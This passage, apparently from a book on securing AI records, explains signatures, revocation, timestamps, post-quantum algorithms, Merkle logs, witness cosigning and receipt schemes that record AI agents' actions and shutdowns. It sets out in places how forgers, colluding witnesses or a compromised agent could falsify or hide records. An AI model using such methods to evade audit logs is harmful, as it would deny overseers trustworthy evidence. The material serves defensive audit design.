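Revoking a certificate does little when it expires after 10 minutes, as Sigstore's do. TanStack's users needed a list of the malicious versions instead. For anyone who had installed one on 11 May, the guidance in the GitHub Advisory Database was to treat the computer as compromised and replace every credential the installation could have reached. But the security company Wiz found that revoking a GitHub token the malware was monitoring could trigger an attempt to delete the user's files. The monitoring program stopped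 after 24 hours.

Birch's key is different because it lasts for years and Birch has used it to sign many genuine reports. If revocation cancelled all those signatures, every client would have to pay for new tests. If it cancelled only signatures made after the theft, the regulator would have to know when each one was made. The regulator can't rely on the date written in the report, because a thief with the key can sign any date.

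A trusted timestamp provides independent evidence of the date. Birch sends the digest of its signed report to a time-stamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The service does not receive the report itself. An entry in a transparency log can also provide this evidence if the log records when it accepted the entry.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents. In this design, each online service an agent uses signs a receipt for what the agent did and places it in a public log. The log's timestamp, rather than the receipt's own, determines whether a signature came before a key was revoked. Otherwise, a service whose key had been compromised could backdate its receipts to before the compromise.

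### A key stolen in March and revoked in May

Suppose a thief copies Birch's private key on 25 March. Birch discovers the theft on 9 May and uses its access records to establish the date. On 11 May, the accreditation body that issued Birch's certificate revokes it with effect from 25 March. The regulator then reviews five reports, all with valid signatures:

| Report | Who really signed it, and when | Date in the report | Trusted timestamp | What the regulator should do |
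|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Birch, 20 March | 20 March | 20 March | Accept the signature |
| B | Birch, 14 April | 14 April | 14 April | Ask Birch to confirm the report and sign it with a new key |
| C | The thief, 2 April | 2 April | 2 April | Ask Birch, which will disown it |
| D | The thief, 20 May | 10 March | None | Refuse to rely on the signature |
| E | Birch, 3 March | 3 March | None | Refuse to rely on the signature without other evidence |

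The regulator cannot see the second column. Reports B and C look equally good to it, because Birch and the thief both held the key in April. Only Birch's own records can distinguish them. Reports D and E also look alike, although one is a forgery and the other is honest. If the regulator received report E on 4 March and kept a reliable record of its arrival, that record can replace a timestamp, but a hospital that first sees report E in June has no such evidence.

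The thief could ask the time-stamping service to stamp report D, but the timestamp would show 20 May and expose the false date. This defence works only if the service's clock is right and its own key is safe. Neither Alder nor Birch should run the service, since either could have a reason to backdate a report.

The effective date of the revocation also affects which reports the regulator accepts. If the accreditation body had revoked the certificate only from 11 May, the regulator would have accepted report C. But Birch may benefit from an earlier date. If report A contained an embarrassing mistake, Birch could disown the report by claiming that the theft happened on 1 March and blaming the thief. The regulator should therefore ask for evidence of when the theft occurred.

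A timestamp shows only the latest date on which a signature could have been made. Report A existed by 20 March, but the timestamp doesn't show whether Birch signed it that day or a year before. The regulator can set an earliest date by issuing a challenge, a random number to be included in the signed text. If the regulator generated 5814 on 4 March and the signed text contains that number, Birch's key must have produced the signature between 4 and 20 March.

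None of this would have helped the regulator when report C arrived on 2 April, because nobody had discovered the theft yet. Whenever the regulator learns of a revocation, it has to recheck the reports it has already accepted. Otherwise, report C will stay on file as a valid pass.

### What a broken algorithm does to old records

A thief who steals Birch's key can sign only as Birch, but someone who finds a fast way to factor the large numbers used in RSA can sign as anyone who uses RSA, because they can calculate the private keys from the public ones. Elliptic-curve signatures, such as the widely used P-256 and Ed25519, rely on a different mathematical problem and have shorter keys. A break in them would have the same effect on their users.

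Suppose the signature algorithm is broken in 2032, and a forger calculates the private key that Birch used in 2026 and signs a passing report for Alder's model, dated March 2026. Birch has no break-in to discover, and the signature is as valid as those on its real reports, so those signatures no longer show that Birch wrote them. Old timestamps can't be trusted either if the time-stamping service used the same algorithm, because the forger can calculate the service's key too.

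An archive can prevent this by renewing the timestamps while the old algorithm is still secure:

1. On 20 March 2026, Birch signs its report with an elliptic-curve key, and a time-stamping service stamps it.
2. In 2027, the archive gathers the report, the signature, the certificate, the revocation records and the first timestamp. It obtains a new timestamp over all of them, signed with a stronger algorithm.
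3. In 2032, someone breaks elliptic-curve signatures. A verifier checks the 2027 timestamp, which is still secure, and learns that the report and its signature already existed in 2027.

If nobody could forge elliptic-curve signatures in 2027, the signature must be genuine. The archive repeats the renewal before the second algorithm weakens. It can do this without Birch, which might no longer exist. Renewal also takes little work, because the archive can put the digests of thousands of records in one list and have the service stamp the list.

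Renewal needs more care when the hash function itself has weakened. A new timestamp on the old digest gives no protection if an attacker can find two files with that digest. The archive has to hash the original files again with a stronger function, so it must keep the files themselves.

The archive must also act before anyone can break the algorithm, and that may happen well before the public learns of it. If an intelligence agency could secretly forge signatures in 2026, a timestamp added in 2027 might preserve one of its forgeries. Investigators may be able to find out when a key was stolen, but there may be no reliable way to learn when an attacker first broke an algorithm.

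Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, uses "harvest now, forge later" to describe attackers collecting signed AI artifacts today and forging signatures once they have the means. He adapts the phrase from "harvest now, decrypt later", in which attackers store encrypted messages until they can read them. The comparison is useful but inexact. Unlike an encrypted message, a signed record can still be protected after an attacker copies it, by renewal. A forger also doesn't need to collect old records, because the public key is enough.

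### Post-quantum signatures

The best-known threat to RSA and elliptic curves is a large quantum computer, which could quickly solve the mathematical problems they rely on. Nobody has built one big enough. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that no known method solves quickly on either kind of machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised several, including the signature algorithms ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

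ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. In a toy version, Birch chooses two secret words, CAT for a pass and DOG for a fail, and publishes their toy digests, 65 and 55. To sign a pass, Birch reveals CAT. Anyone can hash the word, get 65 and know that Birch chose "pass". A forger who wants to sign a fail has to find a word whose digest is 55, and a fast way to factor numbers doesn't help with that.

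With SHA-256 in place of the toy hash, that search is infeasible. Each pair of secrets can safely sign only one message, because a signer who revealed both secrets would have approved both results. SLH-DSA extends the idea so that one public key works for a vast number of messages. But its signatures are large, at about 7,900 to 50,000 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519 and typically about 3,300 for ML-DSA. The size matters on a chip with little memory, but hardly matters when signing a 140-gigabyte model.

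Campbell recommends ML-DSA for signing AI artifacts and describes SLH-DSA as a conservative choice for long-lived archives. He also describes hybrid signatures, in which the signer applies an old algorithm and a post-quantum one to the same content. A verifier that requires both signatures remains safe if either algorithm fails. Older software can check the old signature alone, but then the new one doesn't protect it.

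### The attack on HAWK

Post-quantum algorithms can fail too. HAWK was a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Halving the key strength of a scheme meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps would reduce the work of breaking it to 2⁶⁴ steps, far less than half. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model took about 60 hours to find the attack.

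As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone can check Anthropic's result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com.

No production system used HAWK, so no existing record lost its protection. The discovery also came before the scheme became a standard. But HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so a new algorithm's clean history is limited evidence that it will stay secure for the life of a ten-year archive. This is a reason to use hybrid signatures and archives that can change algorithms.

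On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published further research on lattices. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the company as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had concluded that the research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography. Even so, the research gives archives a reason not to rely on lattices alone, and SLH-DSA does not use them.

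### The undisclosed findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had found flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics underlying the algorithms. According to the statement, they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice research and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

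OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose which algorithms were affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted on 6 December that neither the companies nor the US government had said whether the findings weaken the affected standards or break them completely.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies responded in a joint statement. They acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". That day, the NSA also told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA, 2026). Eight technology companies supported the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition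 to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Britain confirmed the discovery but kept its migration timetable. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the discovery was new and valid, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. The highest-priority British systems still have until the end of 2030 to migrate. Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional", and the NCSC issued a statement urging organisations to meet them.

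Outside experts have tried to identify the affected algorithms from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to look for several unapproved algorithms, including Ed25519 and the smaller elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves such as P-256 and Ed25519 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He considers RSA and the larger curve P-384 possible stopgaps.

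In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same list even without a new attack. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each family, so omitting Ed25519 does not imply that it is insecure.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also collects several hints from people who may know more. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than other people. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. These hints make a problem with 256-bit curves plausible, but they conflict on RSA, and no public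 evidence settles the matter.

The uncertainty matters for AI records because, as Campbell notes, most current signing systems use RSA or elliptic curves, as Figuera's receipts do with Ed25519. The official reassurances also concern today's threats, while a regulator may have to rely on Birch's report for another ten years. Because the companies have withheld the discovery dates, outsiders cannot choose a date after which to distrust signatures that have no timestamp. The weaknesses have always existed, so somebody else could have found them earlier.

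The regulator can have its important records timestamped now with a post-quantum signature, without knowing which guess is right. This wastes very little money if the old algorithms prove sound, whereas a timestamp obtained after they fail may be worthless.

### Deadlines and hardware that cannot change

NIST had set a slower timetable only weeks before the December announcements, in its final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, so organisations may still use them, but at their own risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). A presidential order from June 2026 requires the US government's most important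 systems to have post-quantum signatures by 2031.

NIST may soon bring these dates forward. According to Soghoian's summary, NIST (2026) promised a more aggressive timetable in a statement on 3 December. Even under the current timetable, the retention period for an AI record can run past the cut-off for the algorithm used to sign it. If Alder releases its model in 2026 and has signed the European Union's code for models with systemic risk, it must keep Birch's evaluation until 2036, a year after NIST's final cut-off for the algorithm that Birch probably used.

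The NSA warns that hardware roots of trust, the keys and code in a device on which its other security depends, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The keys that identify AI chips can have this problem, because a chip may be unable to change the algorithm built into it. If that algorithm fails, a smuggler could calculate a real chip's private key from the manufacturer's list of public keys and put it in a dummy server. The dummy would pass the auditor's identity check and answer a location check quickly from Singapore while the real chip ran in China. An archive could preserve the results of past checks by adding new timestamps to the reports, but new checks would need chips with post-quantum keys.

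## How logs and independent witnesses expose rewritten records

Signatures and timestamps protect individual documents, but a custody record is a series of entries. Its keeper can leave out a signed entry, or replace one that the keeper signed, without invalidating any other signature. To expose such a change, the entries have to be linked, and someone other than the keeper has to keep evidence of the record's earlier state.

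### Hash chains

Suppose Alder keeps the custody record of its weights, and Birch and the cloud host send Alder their entries. The record has six entries so far, abbreviated here as MAKE, SEND, TEST, TRAIN, HOST and COPY. TRAIN is the extra day of training after Birch's tests, and COPY is the host's administrator copying the files to a portable drive.

In a hash chain, each entry has a link value computed from its own digest and the previous link value. The toy version doubles the entry's digest, adds the previous link value and keeps the last two digits. MAKE is the first entry and has the digest 68, so the total is 2 × 68 = 136 and its link value is 36. SEND has the digest 87, so the total is 2 × 87 + 36 = 210 and its link value is 10.

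| Entry | Digest | Link value | Link value if TRAIN becomes IDLE (digest 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAKE | 68 | 36 | 36 |
| SEND | 87 | 10 | 10 |
| TEST | 67 | 44 | 44 |
| TRAIN | 65 | 74 | 90 |
| HOST | 75 | 24 | 40 |
| COPY | 81 | 86 | 2 |

If Alder changes TRAIN to IDLE to hide the extra training and leaves everything else alone, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 90 where the record has 74. But Alder can also recompute the chain and replace the last three link values with 90, 40 and 2, which makes the altered chain as consistent as the original. A stronger hash function doesn't prevent this, because Alder doesn't need a collision. It only has to hash the new entries normally, and a laptop can compute a million SHA-256 digests in about a second.

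If Birch and the host sign their own entries, Alder cannot reword them. Alder can still change its own entry from TRAIN to IDLE and sign the new version. Anyone else who kept a copy of the old final value, 86, can detect the change. A regulator that noted 86 on 2 April and later receives a six-entry chain ending in 2 knows that Alder has rewritten something.

### Merkle trees

With a hash chain, the regulator has to read and recompute the whole record to check a single entry. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting digests in pairs, and so on until only one digest, called the root, is left.

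The host then moves the files to another data centre (MOVE, digest 29) and loads the model for customers (LOAD, digest 61), bringing the record to eight entries. H(x, y) denotes the digest of two digests, x and y, taken together. In the toy version, H(x, y) is the last two digits of x + 2y.

| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 68, 87, 67, 65, 75, 81, 29, 61 |
| Pairs | 42, 97, 37, 51 |
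| Fours | 36, 39 |
| Root | 14 |

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the regulator holds the root, 14, and wants to check that the sixth entry is COPY. It computes the digest of COPY, 81, and Alder supplies three others: 75 for the neighbouring entry, 51 for the neighbouring pair and 36 for the other half of the tree. The regulator then works up to the root:

H(36, H(H(75, 81), 51)) = H(36, H(37, 51)) = H(36, 39) = 14

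The regulator has not seen the other seven entries, which may be confidential. The proof contains one digest for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries. A log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, therefore requires twenty digests, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the regulator saved the root when the log had six entries. Write T₁₋₄ for the digest that covers entries 1 to 4, and so on. Alder supplies T₁₋₄ = 36, T₅₋₆ = 37 and T₇₋₈ = 51, and the regulator computes two roots from them:

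- The old root is H(T₁₋₄, T₅₋₆) = H(36, 37) = 10, which matches the one it saved.
- The new root is H(T₁₋₄, H(T₅₋₆, T₇₋₈)) = H(36, H(37, 51)) = 14, which matches the one Alder now presents.

Both calculations use the digests 36 and 37, so the first six entries have not changed. If Alder had replaced TRAIN with IDLE, T₁₋₄ would be 68 and the new root would be 46. With a secure hash function, Alder could not find digests that lead to both the saved root and the rewritten one.

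The log's operator signs each root together with the number of entries. This signed statement, called a checkpoint, commits the operator to everything in the log up to that point.

### Two histories from one log

A consistency proof checks the log only against what one observer has already seen, so Alder can deceive two observers by keeping two logs. Suppose a customer has paid for the improved model and knows about the extra training, while Alder wants the regulator to believe that Birch tested the final version. From the fourth entry on, Alder shows the customer a log containing TRAIN and the regulator a log containing IDLE. After eight entries, the customer's root is 14 and the regulator's is 46. Alder adds every later entry to both logs, so both observers keep receiving valid proofs.

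Equivocation means showing different versions of one record to different people. Treitz (2026) points out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that each party's check covers only its own earlier views of the log, so equivocation is detected only when different parties compare what they have seen.

The regulator and the customer can easily compare their checkpoints. Alder signed both for eight entries, but their roots differ. The two signed checkpoints prove the equivocation to anyone without revealing any entries. If the checkpoints covered different numbers of entries, the observers would ask Alder for a consistency proof between them, which it could not produce.

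Engineers call this exchange of checkpoints gossip. In practice, the regulator may not know that the customer exists, and a comparison next month comes too late if the regulator approves the model today. Gossip among web browsers is even harder, because browsers have no standard way to contact each other. An attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can also block the exchange.

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed making the comparison before anyone relies on a record. Independent witnesses see each new statement first, and users reject any statement without enough of the witnesses' signatures. For Alder's log it would work like this:

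1. Alder sends each witness its new checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, stores the new checkpoint and signs it. This second signature is a cosignature.
3. Alder attaches the cosignatures to the checkpoint.
4. The regulator accepts an entry only if its inclusion proof leads to a checkpoint with enough cosignatures.

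A witness that has signed root 14 for a log of eight entries will refuse to sign root 46 for a log of the same length. The regulator can check everything offline, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking its connection.

### How many witnesses are enough

Alder could still send one version to some witnesses and the other to the rest, and it might persuade a few to sign both. The regulator and the customer therefore have to require so many cosignatures that Alder could not collect enough for both versions.

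Let n be the number of witnesses, f the number that collude with Alder, and k the number of cosignatures that a checkpoint needs. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2k cosignatures between them. Each of the n − f honest witnesses will sign at most one of the two, and each of the f colluding witnesses may sign both. Alder can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f cosignatures, and two conflicting histories cannot both pass if

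2k > n + f.

Colluding witnesses can also do harm by refusing to sign anything. The log keeps working without them only if the honest witnesses are enough by themselves, which means that

k ≤ n − f.

With seven witnesses, two of them colluding, only k = 5 meets both conditions:

| Cosignatures required (k) | Needed for two histories (2k) | Most that Alder can collect (n + f) | Can both histories pass? | Does the log work if two witnesses refuse? |
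|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | 9 | No | No |

Witnesses 1 and 2 collude and sign both versions. When k = 4, Alder shows only the regulator's version to witnesses 3 and 4, and only the customer's version to witnesses 5 and 6. Each version then has four cosignatures, and Alder doesn't need witness 7. When k = 5, each version needs three honest witnesses as well as the two colluders, so Alder would need six honest witnesses, but there are only five.

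Together the two conditions require n > 3f, so tolerating two colluders takes at least seven witnesses. Syta and colleagues give the same rule as n = 3f + 1 and note that with more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 colluders could not rewrite history. Computer scientists call the problem Byzantine agreement, and current designs use the same arithmetic. *FinWhale* (2026), a protocol for keeping many computers in agreement, sets its threshold at (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, which gives 5 for seven witnesses and two colluders. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026) tested an audit log that needs a quorum of signatures for each position. In 50 trials for each fleet size, a dishonest member signed two different records for the same position. In every trial, all the honest members detected the conflict and no conflicting record entered the log.

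A simple majority of witnesses can fail if even one is dishonest. Suppose three of five witnesses have to sign. One dishonest witness can sign both versions of the log while two honest witnesses sign the first and the other two sign the second, so each version gets three signatures. Preventing this requires 2k > n + f, where k is the number of signatures required, n is the number of witnesses and f is the number who are dishonest. Here 2k is 6, which exceeds 5 + f only when f is zero.

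The calculation also applies only if the regulator and the customer recognise the same witnesses. If they rely on two separate groups of seven, Alder can show each group a different history, even if every witness is honest.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

Public logs of this kind came into wide use because of attacks on the certificate authorities that vouch for websites' keys. According to Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach of the Dutch authority DigiNotar, an intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The intruder compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering, so it could not draw firm conclusions from the logs about what had happened.

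IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that the intruder issued 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names and went undetected for more than a month. One certificate, for google.com, was used to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reported 298,140 affected internet addresses. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt that September.

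DigiNotar's logs had the same weakness as Alder's hash chain, because the intruder could reach the only copy. Under Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, which are Merkle trees run by other organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and browsers reject certificates that lack promises from at least two logs. Monitors read the logs and alert the owners of the domain names. A thief with a certificate authority's key can still issue a certificate for google.com, but browsers will accept it only if it comes with signed promises from the logs, which should then make it visible to Google. The system has exposed misconduct, including rogue certificates from the authority Symantec. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out a second version, but Treitz knew of no software that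 had adopted it.

Browsers check that a log has promised to add a certificate, but not that it has done so. A dishonest log can therefore sign the promise and never add the certificate, and monitors will find nothing. Browsers could request an inclusion proof from the log, but each request would take time and reveal which website the user was visiting. Syta and colleagues observed that an attacker who steals the keys of one certificate authority and two logs can defeat the system. Each browser trusts a pool of seven or eight logs, and any two dishonest ones are enough, so users have to trust that all but one are honest.

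Treitz modelled Certificate Transparency in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols automatically. In the model, the system could identify the authority that issued a false certificate only if the logs were honest. Adding gossip, in which observers exchanged checkpoints, could expose a dishonest log but still not the authority, because the observers did not exchange certificates.

Users of Google's Chrome browser can opt in to an auditing feature that sends Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, and Google checks whether the logs contain them. If Chrome audits a share p of certificates and an attacker uses false ones m times, the chance that at least one use is audited is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is 1 percent, that chance is 99.3 percent for 500 uses, but only 1 percent for a single use against one victim. The protection also depends on Google acting on the reports,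 since nobody else can tell whether it has ignored one.

Cosigning protects a lone victim better, because the attacker has to show the false statement to witnesses before the victim will accept it. The objection in 2015 was that thousands of separate signatures would be slow to collect and check. Syta and colleagues addressed this with CoSi, a protocol that combines the cosignatures into one signature of about 100 bytes. In their tests, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, and adding CoSi to an existing certificate log took 315 lines of code.

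The idea may now extend to web certificates themselves. A draft standard at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, describes certificates that contain an authority's signature, cosignatures from outside parties and an inclusion proof. A browser could use the proof to check that a certificate is in the log, rather than rely on a promise that it will be added.

### The witness networks of 2026

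Sigsum, a free logging system for software signatures, has used witnesses from the start. Its designers assume that an attacker holds the signer's private key, the log's private key and a few of the witnesses' keys. The attacker can make a false signature that verifies, but cannot get people to accept it without placing it in the log, where the real signer can see it.

Users of Sigsum follow a policy that lists the logs and witnesses they trust and the number of cosignatures they need. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first ready-made policy for real use, which names two logs and three witnesses. Releases of the encryption tool age already rely on it. Three companies run the witnesses, but all three have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. The project plans to add more independent witnesses in later policies.

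Rekor, the public log in which Sigstore records signatures, matters to any regulator that accepts Sigstore signatures from Birch. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log and promised that it would include witnessing "soon". NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists integrated witnessing among the new log's features. But Sigstore has since decided to keep the old log as the default for the foreseeable future, partly because the move to post-quantum cryptography will force users to change their software anyway. The regulator should therefore check whether the checkpoint that comes with Birch's signature has any cosignatures.

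NVIDIA chose the new log for one of its software projects so that it could watch for signatures made in the project's name that did not come from a release, since these would point to a stolen identity. On the old log, finding them meant reading every entry from every Sigstore user, and the log grew about 50 times faster than it could be read. A thief's signature could therefore have stayed public without NVIDIA ever finding it. The new log can be read about a hundred times faster, so one computer can keep up.

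Several organisations run witnesses that serve many logs. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small, purpose-built devices that volunteers look after in different places. Google's TrustFabric team vouches for all of them, so only one organisation's reputation is at stake.

Other operators are still mostly at the testing stage. Google reported in 2026 that it was running test witnesses and preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes an independent operator at the same stage, whose witnesses already have post-quantum keys. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its test witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs". A regulator that wanted seven independent witnesses with a commitment to stay online would have trouble finding them today, but it could ask national laboratories, universities and foreign regulators to run some.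 Running a witness takes little work, because the witness only stores the latest checkpoint of each log and checks short proofs.

### Receipts for what AI systems do

Custody records and evaluation reports rarely change, but a deployed AI system can make thousands of decisions an hour. Three designs from 2026 apply logs and witnesses to records of those decisions.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a standard format that separates four events an ordinary log tends to merge. Suppose the regulator orders Alder's model shut down. A Decision record shows that somebody decided to stop it, and a Control record shows that the host sent or received the command. An Execution record shows that a program tried to carry out the command, and an Effect record shows that an observer found the model no longer answering. None of these records implies the next. If the Execution record is missing, AIREP's software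 reports it as missing and does not count the shutdown as successful.

AIREP also grades how far each record can be trusted:

- **Core:** the record is well formed and its digests match. Anyone could have made it.
- **Authenticated:** the record also has a valid signature from a producer whose key the verifier accepts.
- **Witnessed:** an independent witness has also signed the latest link of the chain, its length and the time.

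For AIREP's top grade, a witness must have signed the chain's length, so a verifier can detect when a keeper cuts entries off the end of its log. The witness must be independent under the verifier's own policy, and a different key is not enough, since one party can hold many keys. But AIREP can award the grade with a single witness, and with n = 1 the threshold rule tolerates no colluders. Abak acknowledges that a dishonest witness can sign two conflicting chains, and that detecting this requires a public log, gossip or several witnesses.

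The AIREP format is still experimental. An outside developer wrote a program to verify AIREP records, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the one mismatch to an error in the expected answer. Nobody outside the project has yet built a program that produces records in the same version of the format.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines the moment before an entry reaches any log. If a system answers the user before writing its record, a crash in between leaves no record of what it did. In Beshane's prototype, a filter decides whether to allow a request to an AI model, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the computer had finished writing the record to permanent storage.

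The prototype handled about 27,000 requests per second when it didn't wait for storage, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for every record to be stored, it handled about 240 per second, at 16 milliseconds each. A user who waits several seconds for a language model wouldn't notice the delay, but a large service would need many such machines, because each one writes its records in strict order and extra processor threads don't help.

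A user who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record. If the log has been shortened, the receipt gives an investigator outside evidence that it was once longer. The prototype also gathers its records into signed Merkle trees, each linked to the one before, and can seal 100,000 records in about a tenth of a second. Beshane notes that a signer could still keep two versions of this series of trees unless users compare the versions or an outside witness signs them.

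In both designs, the operator of the AI system writes the record. Figuera instead proposes receipts that come from the services an agent uses. Suppose Alder uses an AI agent to manage its files, and the agent downloads the four weight files from a storage company. The agent's own log could leave out the download because of a bug, an attacker or Alder's wishes. The storage company's receipt, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read it, would still appear in a public log with witnesses. The agent never holds the storage company's key, so it cannot forge or alter the receipt.

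The storage company needs the owner's public key to encrypt the receipt. If the agent could supply the key, a compromised agent would supply the attacker's. The owner's key is therefore part of the signed token that authorises the agent to use the service, and changing the key would invalidate the token. The owner later searches the log for the token's digest and decrypts the matching receipts. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond of computing time.

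The log might return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would verify, because an inclusion proof shows that an entry is present, not that a search has found every match. Figuera suggests three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several logs. A larger obstacle is that services gain little from issuing receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Regulation could change this, for example by requiring any company that stores the weights of a powerful model to issue a receipt for each download.

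### False entries and missing ones

Most witnesses never read the log's entries. According to transparency.dev, a witness for a log of device software cannot tell whether the software is legitimate, because it checks only that new entries were added without changing old ones. If Birch logs a false test result, seven honest witnesses will still cosign the checkpoint that covers it. Their cosignatures help an investigator, because Birch cannot later deny making the claim or correct it unnoticed.

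Witnesses can do more if they know what to look for. Syta and colleagues suggest that a witness could refuse to sign a timestamp far from the current time, or a second version of a program under a version number already in use. A witness for AI evaluations could likewise refuse a second report with the same reference number. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) goes furthest. In its log of hardware speed tests, the witness is a second physical device that repeats the measurement and cosigns only if it gets exactly the same result. This catches a false number unless both devices are rigged, but it works only for results that a second machine can reproduce exactly.

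An event that nobody logs is harder to deal with. If the host's administrator copies the weights and no COPY entry reaches Alder, the log remains consistent and witnesses cannot tell that an entry is missing. Browsers address this problem by rejecting certificates that lack evidence of logging. A storage system could similarly release files only after it receives a cosigned proof that the request is in the log. Sigsum's designers list emergency access to systems among the possible uses of their log. An administrator who can remove the disk from the machine can still bypass the storage system's check.

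A witnessed log could also be used to register evaluations in advance, which is needed to detect selective disclosure. Alder's three failed evaluations would leave three opening entries with no published result, and the regulator could ask about them. Evaluations by an evaluator outside the scheme would not appear in the log.

A witnessed log can expose back-dating, although it cannot prevent someone from entering a false date. If Alder approves the host's security in April but dates the approval to March, the entry will still come after others that the witnesses had already cosigned in April, and its position will show that Alder wrote it late.

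Common ownership can defeat the threshold calculation, because one order from a parent company can make several witnesses dishonest at once. Suppose three of the seven witnesses belong to the same group. If the group decides to help Alder, the number of dishonest witnesses, f, is 3 instead of 2, and requiring five cosignatures is no longer enough, because 2k = 10 is not greater than n + f = 10. The three can sign both versions, and a different pair of honest witnesses can supply the remaining two cosignatures for each. Raising k to 6 would block this, but then any two witnesses could stop the log by going offline. The regulator would do better to count the group as one witness and find others in different countries and under different owners. Signatures can't show who owns a witness, so the regulator has to find out by other means.

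## Evidence that a stated computation was really run

Suppose Birch's report contains the sentence "Birch ran this test on this model and the score was 92." The signature shows that someone used Birch's key, a timestamp limits when they could have done so, and a witnessed log shows that nobody has reworded the sentence since. The real score could still be 61. These tools address four of the five premises behind the regulator's conclusion, but not the premise that the statement is true.

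To check a claim that a model scored 92 on a test, the regulator can rely on a processor's report of what it ran, repeat some of the work, or check a mathematical proof that the test gives that score on that model.

### How a processor reports what it is running

Hardware attestation is a report of what software a processor is running, signed with a key held inside the processor. The software usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates, so that even the machine's administrators should be unable to read or change it. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer.

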